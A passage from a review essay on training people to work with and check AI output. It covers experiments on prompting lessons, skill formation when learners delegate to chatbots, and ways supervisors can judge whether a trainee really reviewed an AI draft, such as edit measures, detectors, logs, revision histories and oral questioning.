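Bashardoust and colleagues compare the scores for each paper before and after training. The workshop seems to have improved posts about hospitalisation and worsened those about gun violence, and they suggest that it may have suited one subject better. But the journalists who covered gun violence before training and hospitalisation afterwards wrote the better posts on both papers, by 0.62 and 0.75 points. If they were simply the stronger group, the workshop may have had no effect on quality. The average change across the two papers was close to zero. Bashardoust and colleagues also describe both changes as non-significant in the text, but their results table gives p-values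 below 0.05.

The workshop did change how the journalists worked and saw themselves. The share who refined their prompts over several attempts rose from 55% to 72%, and their average rating of their own expertise rose from 3.4 to 3.7 out of 7. If asked, they might have said the training had worked. But the study had no untrained group, so some of the change could have come from an extra two hours with ChatGPT.

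### Teaching the subject instead of the tool

People may get more from AI if they know what to ask about. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The researchers randomly gave some novices in this group a roadmap of the essential topics in a recommended order, and had others study an extra hour a day.

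Novices with the roadmap scored 0.45 out of 1 on the final test, compared with 0.38 for those with ChatGPT alone and 0.37 for those who studied for an extra hour a day. The evidence for the roadmap is weak (p between 0.05 and 0.10), but the roadmap seems to have helped more than three extra hours of study. Scores also varied less with the roadmap, and the students who were least skilled with AI appeared to gain the most. This is plausible because a novice alone with a chatbot doesn't know which topics are missing. The roadmap may also have shown students what the test would cover.

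Anand and Idan recommend short training in how to prompt an AI and check its answers, because students who were already good at this gained more from ChatGPT, but they did not test such training. Students who are skilled with AI may also be more curious or persistent, and a short course would not supply those traits. Anand and Idan also describe their measure of the skill inconsistently. They list it among the students' self-assessments but later say they inferred it from performance.

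Teaching a way of thinking can also change work done with AI. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment the company ran with researchers at Bocconi University in Milan. More than 1,000 first-year students wrote marketing recommendations for the university's shop. Some had ChatGPT, some did a causal reasoning exercise unrelated to AI, some had both and some had neither.

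Access to ChatGPT raised scores by almost a full point on a five-point scale. The reasoning exercise did not raise scores, but students who did it explained more clearly why their ideas might work and when they might fail. Their ideas also differed more from those of their classmates. Students who had both ChatGPT and the exercise got the benefits of each. The graders looked only at how well the recommendations would make the shop better known and more used, so they had no reason to reward an unusual idea. A teacher who looked only at the scores would have seen no reason to keep the exercise. However, a wider range of ideas isn't necessarily better, and nobody tested whether any of the ideas would increase sweatshirt sales.

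### Judging one's own work and the AI's

Calibration is the match between how good people think their work is and how good it is. *Rethinking AI-assisted writing instruction* (Dai, 2026) compared training in calibration with training in how to use AI comments. Over six weeks, 120 English majors at a Chinese university wrote four essays. They wrote the first and last without AI, and Claude gave them 15 to 20 comments on each of the middle two.

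Dai randomly assigned 30 students to each of four groups. The first group received only the comments. The second learned a script for handling them: identify the problem, decide whether the comment is valid, make the change, and check that it worked. The third received calibration training, where students studied sample essays of different quality, predicted their own marks, compared them with the teachers' marks, and looked for a pattern in their mistakes. The fourth received both the script and the calibration training.

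| | Improvement from first to final draft, out of 100 | Average error in predicting own mark | Predictions more than 5 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI comments only | 3.1 | 4.2 | 23% |
| Comments and script | 6.1 | 4.4 | 33% |
| Comments and calibration | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5% |
| Comments, script and calibration | 7.9 | 4.6 | 30% |

Students with the script improved about twice as much between drafts as those without it, and made more changes to structure and argument. They still improved their drafts more on the last essay, when they had no AI comments. The training took only 15 to 25 minutes plus short reviews, but students also had to write down what they did with each comment and why, which probably made it harder to accept all the comments without reading them.

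Learning to use comments did not make students better judges of their own work. The script group was, if anything, slightly more overconfident than the group that received only comments. Trainees may recognise that a draft has improved and still overestimate how good it is.

Until someone repeats this experiment, it is better evidence for the script than for calibration training. Students who had only calibration training predicted their marks best, but they had also started with smaller errors, which Dai allows for in the analysis. A larger problem is that students who had both kinds of training did the same calibration exercise and predicted no better than students who had neither. Dai suggests that judging comments and judging oneself may compete for attention, but the calibration-only group may also have been unusual.

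Trainees can also practise judging the AI. In *Pre-service Teacher Perceptions of ChatGPT for Lesson Plan Generation* (Kalenda, Rath and colleagues, 2024), 59 trainee teachers worked through a guided analysis of lesson plans by ChatGPT. Afterwards they rated ChatGPT lower on its ability to write a complete plan in their subject or a detailed one for a substitute teacher. They still meant to use it in their jobs, mostly for ideas and outlines that they would revise.

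The lower ratings were probably justified, given how badly many AI lesson plans scored when Großmann and colleagues marked them. But the ratings don't show that the exercise improved the trainees' judgement, because the study had no comparison group and measured neither catch rates nor false-alarm rates. Its most useful finding for teachers may be that trainees criticised an AI plan much more freely than they usually criticise one by a classmate or an established author. An AI draft is therefore good material for a class on what makes a lesson plan work.

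Better habits in using AI don't always lead to better marks. Gizmodo reports a University of Massachusetts comparison of two classes, only one of which had access to AI. Students in that class became more confident and more used to editing AI text, finding its mistakes and preferring their own answers. They also spent less time on homework and exam preparation, but their exam scores and final grades were no different from those of the other class. With only two classes, ordinary differences between them could account for some of this.

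### What the successful guidance had in common

None of these trials changed one feature of the guidance at a time, so the features shared by the guidance that worked are only reasonable guesses at why it worked. The most convincing is that people used the guidance while they worked. The construction students followed their script on every topic, and Dai's students recorded a decision on each comment. The Nottingham students, the consultants and the journalists received advice beforehand and had to remember to apply it. The Gap routine is the exception, since people were supposed to follow it during the task and did badly. But it needed a second person and a working call, while a student could complete the construction script alone.

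Successful guidance was also specific. Telling students to "use AI as a tutor" improved their prompts a little, but showing them what such a prompt looks like helped a lot. The length of the training mattered much less. Three minutes of good examples changed the Toronto students' prompts more than the two-hour workshop seems to have changed the journalists' posts, although the two trials measured different things. Practice with feedback is worth the extra time mainly when the skill has to last.

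People also tended to improve mostly at what they had practised. Lessons on prompts improved prompts but not exam marks, and training in causal reasoning improved explanations but not rubric scores. A supervisor should therefore decide what needs to improve before choosing a course. A course on prompting is unlikely to help trainees catch errors in AI drafts. General knowledge about AI may not be enough either, since a 20-hour course did not fully protect physicians from a chatbot's wrong suggestions.

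Practice at finding errors would be more direct. A supervisor could give trainees the lease and the AI draft of the café memo, which still gives the wrong notice period, treats the telephone call as notice and omits one condition. The draft should also contain several correct paragraphs, to show whether trainees mark sound text as wrong. Trainees would mark the faults, write down how many they think they missed, and then see the answers. Nobody has tested this exercise on trainees, but it gives them quick feedback. In Shaw and Nave's later experiment, that kind of feedback, together with payment, helped people reject wrong AI answers.

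## What trainees can do once the AI is gone

Practice at finding errors works only if trainees know enough to recognise them. In the café case, someone who has never worked through a notice clause has no reason to doubt that a telephone call counts as notice, however carefully he reads the draft. A trainee who leaves a task to AI for years may end up responsible for checking work he never learned to do.

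Good work done with AI doesn't show that a trainee can do it alone. Writing develops the author's judgement as well as producing a text, as the economic historian Johan Fourie argues, and AI can improve the text while weakening the judgement. In a trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) that Contractor and Reyes describe, 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned to program over ten sessions. Those with an AI code generator did 1.67 standard deviations better during training, a very large difference, but no better on a test without AI straight afterwards. Bassner and colleagues (2026) found much the same with university students in Munich, where AI improved students' Java exercises but not their knowledge.

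### A week after the essay

The Middlebury students learned more with AI, by 0.28 SD on the first test and 0.21 SD a week later, and they also wrote better essays unaided. The first gain is probably a little too high, because students allowed to use AI were more likely to break the rules by looking things up during that test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for 17 to 22% of the gain. No student seems to have cheated a week later, so cheating probably didn't inflate the second gain, although the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

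Both groups spent nearly all of their 35 minutes on the task. Students with AI spent a slightly smaller share of that time writing (about five percentage points less) and a slightly larger share reading and searching. The experiment therefore shows how AI affects learning when it saves no time, but Contractor and Reyes point out that many students use AI to finish ordinary coursework sooner.

The graders' marks for each attribute give some indication of what the students kept. The table gives the advantage of the group allowed to use AI, in standard deviations.

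| Attribute | First essay, AI allowed | Second essay, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | +0.31 | +0.15 |
| Style and clarity | +0.29 | +0.27 |
| Accuracy | +0.29 | +0.22 |
| Evidence and examples | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Relevance to the question | +0.12 | +0.20 |

Organisation improved the most with AI and the least without it, while use of evidence showed nearly the reverse. This makes sense if the chatbot organised some of the first essays for the students, who had to rely on the examples they remembered when they wrote without it a week later. But the differences between attributes are small enough to be due to chance.

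How students used the chatbot seems to have made a larger difference. A research assistant read the chats and found that 46 students used it only for help such as explanations and feedback, seven only had it do the work, and 20 did both. The seven who only had it do the work scored 1.50 SD higher on their first essays than students without AI, and a detector flagged 86% of their text as machine-written. A week later, they scored 0.14 SD lower than students without AI on essays and 0.24 SD lower on tests. The students who asked only for help scored just 0.09 SD above average on their first essays, but they were ahead on both tests, by 0.34 SD and then 0.24 SD.

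As expected, the delegators' essays got worse, since AI had written most of the earlier ones. More interestingly, a week later they showed no sign of having learned more than students who never had AI. Seven people are too few to establish this, and they chose how to use the chatbot. The grouping is also uncertain, because an AI model that sorted the same students' chats counted 18 delegators instead of seven.

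### Tutoring and delegation

Contractor and Reyes's model explains why the same chatbot could help some students and not others. In slightly simplified notation, a student's knowledge and the quality of an essay the student writes are:

Knowledge = (a + t)·r + b·w

Essay quality = w + k·Knowledge

- r and w are the effort the student puts into research and writing.
- a and b are how much the student learns from each unit of that effort.
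- t is how much more the student learns from each unit of research with an AI tutor.
- k is how much the student's knowledge improves the essay.

The student wants both knowledge and a good essay, but each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. If AI writes the essay, gaining knowledge is the only reason left to make an effort.

Suppose a, b and k are all 1, an AI tutor adds 0.5 to what each unit of research teaches, and the student cares equally about knowledge and the essay. With a cost of effort of (r² + w²)/2, the student's best choices are:

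| | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI as tutor | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| AI as tutor, and AI writes the essay | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

Students who delegate their work to an AI tutor learn less than students without AI, even though the students who learn most use the same tutor.

In the model, delegation is also tempting because it saves effort. With the tutor's help, this student could write an essay of quality 10.5, but would hand the job to an AI even if its essay reached only about 7.4. A student who cared twice as much about knowledge would delegate only if the AI's essay reached about 11.6. A trainee whose supervisor looks only at the finished memo has less reason to care about knowledge, and so more reason to delegate.

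These numbers are illustrative. The model's assumption that students learn nothing from an essay the AI writes for them may be too pessimistic, since someone who reads that essay closely might learn quite a lot.

### Learning from an AI's example

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that reading a finished text was not a poor substitute for drafting and revising when the writing was simpler than legal work. We would expect the opposite if, as Cline argues, lawyers learn by drafting and then revising what a senior has marked up. The researchers gave 2,238 people a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more" and "make reading easy". Some then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter alone, some practised with an AI tool that instantly revised the letter to follow the principles, and some didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote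 a different letter without AI.

People who had practised with the tool wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 SD at first and 0.41 SD the next day, although they had spent slightly less time practising and typed much less. People who had practised alone did no better the next day than those who hadn't practised at all.

In a later experiment with 2,997 people, practice with the tool also beat personal revisions and comments from professional editors by 0.20 SD. The editors had an average of 25 years' experience. Another experiment suggests why. People who only looked at an AI-revised letter, without practising further, improved as much as those who practised with the tool, and the benefit lasted at least a day.

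The test favoured people who had seen the AI's output, though, because raters scored the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, which made the output a model answer. When other raters chose which applicant they would rather interview, the AI group's advantage over people who had practised alone was much smaller (54% against 50%), and its advantage over the editors disappeared.

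It is also unclear how far the result extends. A cover letter has a standard form, and a person can learn to write shorter sentences and use clearer formatting from one good example. Writing the café memo depends on noticing that a telephone call isn't written notice, which a trainee wouldn't learn from a well-written memo about a different lease. The result gives trainees a good reason to compare their own draft with a better one after a lesson on what makes it better, but it is weaker evidence that they can skip drafting.

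### Training with AI and working with AI

Most experiments measure what people learn from AI together with the help it gives them at the time. He, Li and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Tool and Tutor?*, a study of 336 second-year medical students at a Chinese hospital. The AI was an image-reading model that outlines possible nodules on a lung scan, measures them and estimates the chance of cancer.

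All the students attended the same one-hour lecture and then watched a 25-minute lesson in which an expert discussed ten real cases. For half of the students, the scans in the lesson carried the AI's markings, and the lecturer explained each one. Every student then judged whether the nodules on 30 new scans were cancerous. Only half of each group had the AI's markings during this test.

Each right answer added the student's confidence rating, from 1 to 10, to the score, and each wrong answer subtracted it. Among students who had the ordinary lesson, having AI during the test raised the score by about 60 points. Among students who took the test without AI, having had AI in the lesson raised it by about 22 points. For a student who always rated their confidence at 6, 60 points is roughly five more right answers, and 22 points is roughly two. Students who had AI in both the lesson and the test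 scored highest.

Students who had learned with AI and then worked alone scored better overall and raised fewer false alarms, but they also missed more cancers. A supervisor who looked only at the overall score would not notice this serious drawback.

Some of the AI's diagnoses were wrong, so the experiment also tested whether students could catch its mistakes. Among students who had AI during the test, those who had also trained with it rejected 15.5% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 22.8% for those who hadn't. But both groups rejected only about two-thirds of its wrong diagnoses. He et al. interpret these results as a sign that training with AI improved understanding, since mere familiarity would have made students accept more of the wrong diagnoses too. Yet better understanding should also have helped them reject more of the wrong diagnoses than the other group did, and the two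 groups rejected about the same share.

All of this happened shortly after the lesson, so we don't know how long the benefit lasted. The lesson also had an expert to explain the AI, which a trainee alone with a chatbot doesn't have.

### When learners did worse

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a clear loss. Anthropic, where they did the research, says they recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several jobs at once. Each engineer built two features with Trio and then took a quiz. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, and the rest had only documentation and web search.

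Engineer's Codex reports that the engineers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than those without it, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. They finished in about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the group without AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The score gap was largest on debugging (finding and fixing faults in code).

Working through errors may explain this. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that engineers without AI ran into three errors each while coding, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors were specific to Trio and matched topics in the quiz. Someone who has just worked out why a program crashed is better prepared for a question about that kind of crash. The errors were not randomly assigned, so this is only a plausible account, but it matters for oversight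 because checking AI code is largely finding faults.

Not everyone who used AI learned less. Shen and Tamkin's abstract, quoted in sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read*, lists six ways of using the assistant, three of which kept people thinking and preserved their learning. Anthropic describes the stronger learners as asking follow-up questions, requesting explanations, or asking about concepts while writing the code themselves. The AI group had only 26 people, an average of about four per pattern, and the engineers chose their own patterns rather than being assigned one.

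The best-known trial in which researchers controlled the kind of AI help comes from school mathematics. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports on 839 Turkish high-school students. As Contractor and Reyes describe it, some practised with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld answers, and some without AI. Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems, but on a later exam without AI they scored 0.19 SD lower than students who had practised without it. Those with the hint version scored 0.01 SD lower, effectively no difference. Withholding answers seems to have prevented the harm without producing any extra learning.

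### Better drafts from the same writers

AI help may also neither harm nor benefit trainees. *A Cynical Pilot Study on AI-Assisted University Student Writing Development* (Thomas and Huntley, 2026) followed 93 first-year students in Japan who wrote five short English essays over a semester. Everyone wrote a first draft in class without AI. One class then revised alone with a checklist, and the other used the checklist to ask ChatGPT for feedback.

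Thomas and Huntley scored only the first drafts, which shows whether the students themselves were improving. Both classes improved by about the same amount between the first essay and the fourth. Thomas and Huntley conclude that ChatGPT improved the final drafts but didn't make the students better writers. They didn't score the final drafts, so the first part of that conclusion is a plausible impression.

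The two classes' first drafts did change differently in two respects, errors and staying on topic. In the class without AI, errors rose from 10.5 to 14.3 per 100 words, while the ChatGPT class hardly changed. Seeing corrections might have helped the ChatGPT class, but that class also spent 45 minutes reading English just before writing, and the other class didn't. The class without AI improved more at staying on topic. However, that measure counted greetings such as "Hello" as irrelevant, so some of the improvement may just be from students leaving out greetings.

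The study has other weaknesses. Students revised at home, where those in the no-AI class could have used ChatGPT. The researchers compared two existing classes instead of assigning students at random. They also dropped the fifth essay from the main analysis after seeing that scores had fallen. They noticed more plagiarism in the ChatGPT class, including in first drafts, and removed the plagiarized first drafts, so some of the results may leave out the students most inclined to delegate.

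### Senior and junior patent lawyers

All these learners were new to the task. Autor and colleagues (2026) included experienced people in *Does AI assistance enhance or erode expertise?*, a three-month experiment on patent drafting. According to Contractor and Reyes, its central result was that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not that of juniors.

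*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) is the registered plan for a trial with up to 350 lawyers at firms that draft patents for Google, which also supplied some of the researchers. About two-thirds of the lawyers would be trained to use a specialised AI tool and have access to it in their daily work. At the start and three months later, every lawyer would draft parts of a patent, then criticise and correct two sample drafts. Experts who didn't know who had used AI would score the work for legal strength, technical accuracy, completeness, clarity and "strategic ambiguity", presumably wording that stays broad where this helps the client.

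Seniors may have gained because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were good and why. A senior who sees why a claim is well worded can use the same technique later, while a junior may accept the wording without noticing what makes it good. Juniors may also have been improving quickly anyway, as people do early in a career, so the tool had less to add. A gain in one group with no clear gain in the other doesn't prove that the two groups responded differently.

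If the difference is real, the levelling effect may last only while people use AI, and the lasting benefit may go to those who already know the job.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ much more in what the AI supplied and what learners later had to do without it than in which model they used. The Middlebury students and Shen and Tamkin's engineers all used GPT-4o, but the students learned more with it and the engineers learned less, so the model isn't the main reason for the different results.

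| Experiment | What the AI supplied | Task without AI | Delay | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Mostly explanations | Facts, essay | Up to a week | Gain |
| Lira and colleagues | A revised letter | Another letter | Up to a day | Gain |
| He and colleagues | Marked scans, with an expert | New scans | Short | Better score, more missed cancers |
| Shen and Tamkin | Code and explanations | Quiz on concepts and debugging | None | Loss |
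| Bastani and colleagues | Answers, or only hints | Mathematics exam | After the practice period | Loss with answers, no change with hints |
| Thomas and Huntley | Feedback on drafts | New first drafts | Over a semester | No clear change |
| Autor and colleagues | Help with drafting | Patent drafting | Three months | Gain for seniors only |

People generally retained more when they still had to do the thinking that the later test required. The strongest support comes from trials that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six such trials, including the scripted construction lesson and the Turkish mathematics trial. In four of them, steering people towards explanations, hints or note-taking raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In the other two, the steering made no clear difference.

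Comparisons between people who chose how to use the AI show similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help lowered later unassisted performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

Trainees may learn less with AI partly because they spend less time on the work. Contractor and Reyes describe a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which AI users' exam scores fell mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored the same as those students. Cruces and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their follow-up test. Diligent people may both take longer and learn more, but the pattern fits the Middlebury result, where AI saved no time and students learned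 more.

How well trainees do without AI also depends on the kind of test. Learners could do well on the Middlebury and cover-letter tests by picking up facts or a layout from reading. Debugging and spotting a cancer depend more on having searched for faults before. The Minnesota students, who applied a legal rule well without AI, had read the sources themselves and could consult their own notes. Knowing more helps someone check a draft, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find its faults.

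Trials in medical and dental education give some reason for optimism, mostly about AI as a study aid. Among those that Contractor and Reyes review, 187 dental students in Wuhan who trained for a week with videos and ChatGPT scored 0.67 SD higher on a test of operating skills than those who had only videos. Medical interns who spent two weeks learning heart conditions with ChatGPT did no better than those with ordinary bedside teaching, but both groups scored close to full marks, so the test could show little difference between them. Across 14 trials with students of various ages and subjects, AI raised scores on unassisted tests by an average of 0.19 SD. Few trainees use AI only as a study aid, so this average is a poor guide to how much they learn when AI also writes their memos.

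### Months and years

Professional training takes years, but most of these experiments end within a day or a week. Very few studies follow trainees for months, and none of these experiments follows them from their first supervised tasks until they are checking other people's work.

A study of experienced doctors suggests that the longer-term effects could be different. Scientific American describes endoscopists in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies before they gained access, on some days, to an AI that flags adenomas, a type of precancerous growth. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, their detection rate on days without it was significantly lower. The study compared different periods and patients, so AI may not explain the whole decline. The doctors also already knew how to find adenomas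 without AI, whereas trainees may never acquire that skill.

Long use of AI may also change whom trainees learn from. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers, most of whom thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, because the AI answered first. They still asked about business rules and overall system design. This saves seniors time, but a senior who never hears the implementation questions may not notice that a junior has misunderstood something basic.

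Interviews can't show how much the developers learned, and people are poor judges of this. Middlebury students who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9 points. People who read a description of the first cover-letter experiment instead tended to underestimate AI's benefit, with nearly two-thirds wrongly predicting that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI.

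A better long-term study would randomly assign trainees to different ways of using AI for a year or more and test them regularly without it. The tests should include finding faults in someone else's draft, as the patent-lawyer plan did. A firm or hospital can run a smaller version by having trainees occasionally complete a whole task without AI and comparing the result with their earlier unaided work. If a trainee's unaided work stops improving while their assisted work keeps improving, they need more practice without AI.

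## Judging whether a trainee has overseen the work

Occasional tasks without AI show a supervisor what a trainee can do alone, but not whether he checked a particular memo drafted with AI. An AI draft looks the same whether the trainee accepted it carefully or carelessly, so the supervisor needs evidence from outside the document. An obvious first step is to use software to measure how much the final version differs from the AI's draft.

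### Measuring how much changed

The simplest measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. For their audio description experiment, Do and colleagues built a fuller measure, which they call a contribution index. It divides the credit for a finished description between the AI and the editor:

1. Each AI passage that the editor kept gets a retention score from 0 (completely changed) to 1 (unchanged). Text and timing count for 45% each. Whether the video pauses and whose voice reads the passage count for 5% each.
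2. The software multiplies the number of words in each kept passage by its retention score and adds up the results.
3. It divides the total by the number of words kept, deleted and inserted.

AI share = (kept words × retention score) ÷ (kept words + deleted words + inserted words)

Suppose an editor keeps 100 of the AI's words at a retention score of 0.8, deletes 40 and inserts 60. The AI's share is 80/200, or 40%, and the editor's is 60%. Half of the editor's share comes from the insertions, a third from the deletions and the rest from changes to the words that were kept.

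In the experiment, the AI's average share was 93% with guided drafts and 67% with unguided ones. The same people edited both kinds, so the gap mostly reflects how much the drafts needed fixing. A supervisor who compares the AI's share in two trainees' work therefore needs to know whether the trainees started from equally good drafts.

The index also measures change, which is different from judgement. The next table applies it to a 200-word AI draft.

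| What the trainee did | Trainee's share |
|---|---|
| Deleted 80 words of obvious repetition and read no further | 40% |
| Corrected the notice period in one 20-word sentence, which kept a retention score of 0.9 | 1% |
| Checked every sentence against the lease and found nothing wrong | 0% |
| Never opened the draft | 0% |

Research on translation has found the same problem with edit distance. Do and colleagues cite studies in which small changes took a lot of judgement and large ones were mostly mechanical. *Time Is Effort* (2025) divides editing effort into technical, temporal and cognitive, and edit distance measures only the first. Edit distance also treats every character alike, as *MindCopilot* (2026) points out. Changing "14" to "30" in the café memo alters two characters, while changing "start" to "begin" alters five.

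Do and colleagues' index rose with the time editors spent (rank correlation 0.71, compared with 0.68 for edit distance). But deleting dozens of repeated descriptions also takes time. Edits can introduce mistakes too, and the novice who changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup" got credit for that edit.

If supervisors reward a high human share, trainees can get one by paraphrasing the whole draft. The measure is more useful when the supervisor already knows that the draft needed large changes, such as cutting pages of repetition or adding a missing section. A share close to zero then shows that the trainee didn't make most of those changes.

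### Why AI-text detectors can't settle it

AI-text detectors estimate whether a model wrote a passage. Where trainees are allowed to use AI, even a correct estimate does little to show whether they have overseen the work, because a trainee can check an AI-written paragraph carefully or copy out a wrong one by hand.

Detectors also flag honest users who polish their own writing with AI more often than dishonest users who disguise AI text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model rewrite 642 published abstracts and tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. Neither flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When the model had only polished the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of them and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%, depending on the period. After the researchers ran the AI versions through a "humanizer",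 a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, the detectors flagged about 4% or fewer.

The polishing went beyond correcting grammar, since the AI was prompted for better, more human-sounding prose. The texts were researchers' abstracts, so the rates could differ for trainees' memos.

False accusations are a particular worry for people writing in a second language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 documents that non-native English writers had sent to an editing service. Thirteen public detectors had false-positive rates from 0% to 100% on the documents from before 2023, which the researchers treat as human-written. Professional human editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%.

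These results are a good reason to distrust an unfamiliar detector, but they don't show how often commercial detectors are wrong, because Park and colleagues didn't test any. They also applied one cut-off to all 13 detectors, which may explain some of the extreme rates, and had no native writers for comparison. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on essays written before ChatGPT, although the rates rose when "mixed" results counted as AI use.

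A plagiarism checker can point to the copied source, but, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes, an AI detector can't give evidence for its verdict. Even if the detector is fairly accurate, the supervisor has nothing to check, and a trainee who did the work has no way to dispute the verdict.

### Logs of prompts and decisions

A log can record what the trainee asked the AI, what it produced and what the trainee did in response. The course described in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) requires students to log their exact prompts, the outputs, their verification steps and any discrepancies they found. Teachers mark both the work and the completeness of the log.

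The verification steps are the most useful part for a supervisor. Anyone with the lease can, in a minute, test a specific claim such as "Checked the notice period against clause 8", which is not possible with "Reviewed for accuracy".

Many entries are closer to the second kind. In the Sydney journals, Shakiba and Chaffey could not tell what the student had done in 23 of 172 reported interventions (13.4%). They warn that a missing report doesn't mean the student did nothing. A good log should therefore include what the trainee checked, even when the output seemed perfect.

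Keeping a log can improve oversight as well as record it. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion relied on an invented theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. The researchers randomly assigned some students to explain in writing why they accepted or rejected each suggestion. Those students accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who only had to choose. They were no less likely to accept the sound ones (86% against 81%).

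This is a large improvement for such a simple requirement, although the comparison covered only 129 students in a single class activity. Many of the explanations were superficial, so how thorough an entry is doesn't prove whether the trainee thought about the decision.

Logs are easy to collect but take time to write and read. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who ask for 50 to 75 words on each AI output, so ten entries would be longer than the café memo.

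These records are also easy to fake. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where about 70 computing educators compared experiences. One had asked students for transcripts of their evaluations of AI work, and the students had AI produce those too. Another said that students tend to declare no AI use to avoid filling in the details. Participants in the workshop's session on fairness generally thought such records were useful for reflection but not reliable enough for grading. These are teachers' impressions, but they fit what one would expect when a written log earns marks.

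### Revision histories

A revision history shows when text was added and how it was later changed. It takes no extra work from the trainee, since many programs already save one. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) tested whether such records can reveal someone who pastes in a whole AI answer and changes it only lightly. They compared real writing and programming sessions with simulated pasting, because no public dataset recorded people actually doing this.

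A simple rule, flagging any writing session with a single burst of more than 511 characters, caught 97% of simulated pasting cases and wrongly flagged 1.7% of real sessions. If 20 of 1,000 essays were pasted, the rule would correctly flag about 19 and wrongly flag about 17, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong. A more complex model wrongly flagged only one of 1,447 real sessions, but people who paste may be less predictable than the simulated cases.

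A sudden block of text may have an innocent explanation, such as dictation, a template or a draft written in another program. Where trainees are allowed to start from an AI draft, the supervisor should expect a large paste. What happens after the paste is more informative. If a four-page memo appears in one block and goes to the partner two minutes later, the trainee can't have checked it properly in that document. Leaving it open for an hour doesn't show that he checked it, since he may have been doing something else.

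Revision histories are weakest at detecting when a trainee carelessly accepts AI text a little at a time. The writers in Davalos and Zhang's data kept 93% of the characters the AI inserted. They may have chosen good suggestions or accepted them without thinking, and the timing looks the same either way. Someone determined to hide a paste can also retype the text at a natural pace. Davalos and Zhang recommend using a flag only to start a conversation in which the trainee and supervisor look at the same timeline.

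### Asking the trainee to explain

Asking trainees to explain their work is often the quickest way to tell whether they have overseen it. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes business students at New York University who handed in thoughtful project analyses, though many could not explain a single decision in them when questioned in class. A teacher at the computing workshop noticed that students who had done their own work answered within thirty seconds and knew where to look in their code, while others spent ten minutes searching through what they had submitted.

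A trainee's spoken explanation shows whether he understands the work now, but not whether he checked it before handing it in, since he could have studied it afterwards. Some workshop participants had seen students do well by carefully studying AI-written work. This may matter less to a supervisor than to an examiner, because a trainee who can defend every paragraph has at least learned what it means.

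A trainee can easily rehearse a summary, so the supervisor should change a fact of the case. In the café case, she could ask the trainee what he would recommend if the client had emailed the landlord three weeks ago. He would have to find out whether an email counts as written notice under the lease and work out how many of the thirty days remain. She could also ask which sentence in the AI's draft he trusted least and how he checked it.

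The main drawback of oral exams is the time they take. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that it would cost about $750 for two people to examine 36 students for 25 minutes each, or roughly $21 a student. They had a voice AI conduct the exams and three language models grade them, and put the full running cost of a half-hour exam at about $3.40. Writing the exam took another four to eight hours. They have not compared the grades with those of experts marking blind, so the accuracy of the grading is less well established than its low cost.

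Speaking also puts some people at a disadvantage. In the two groups that took the AI exam, 83% and 63% of survey respondents found it more stressful than a written one, and international students said they struggled to express what they knew in English under pressure. A poor answer can result from nerves or difficulty with the language as well as ignorance, so it is fairer to let the trainee look at the memo and take time to think. Speed is a poor guide anyway. In the first group, the shortest exam, at nine minutes, received the highest score.

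Supervisors with many trainees can question a few each week without announcing who is next. This saves time and still gives every trainee a reason to be ready.

### Drafts with planted errors

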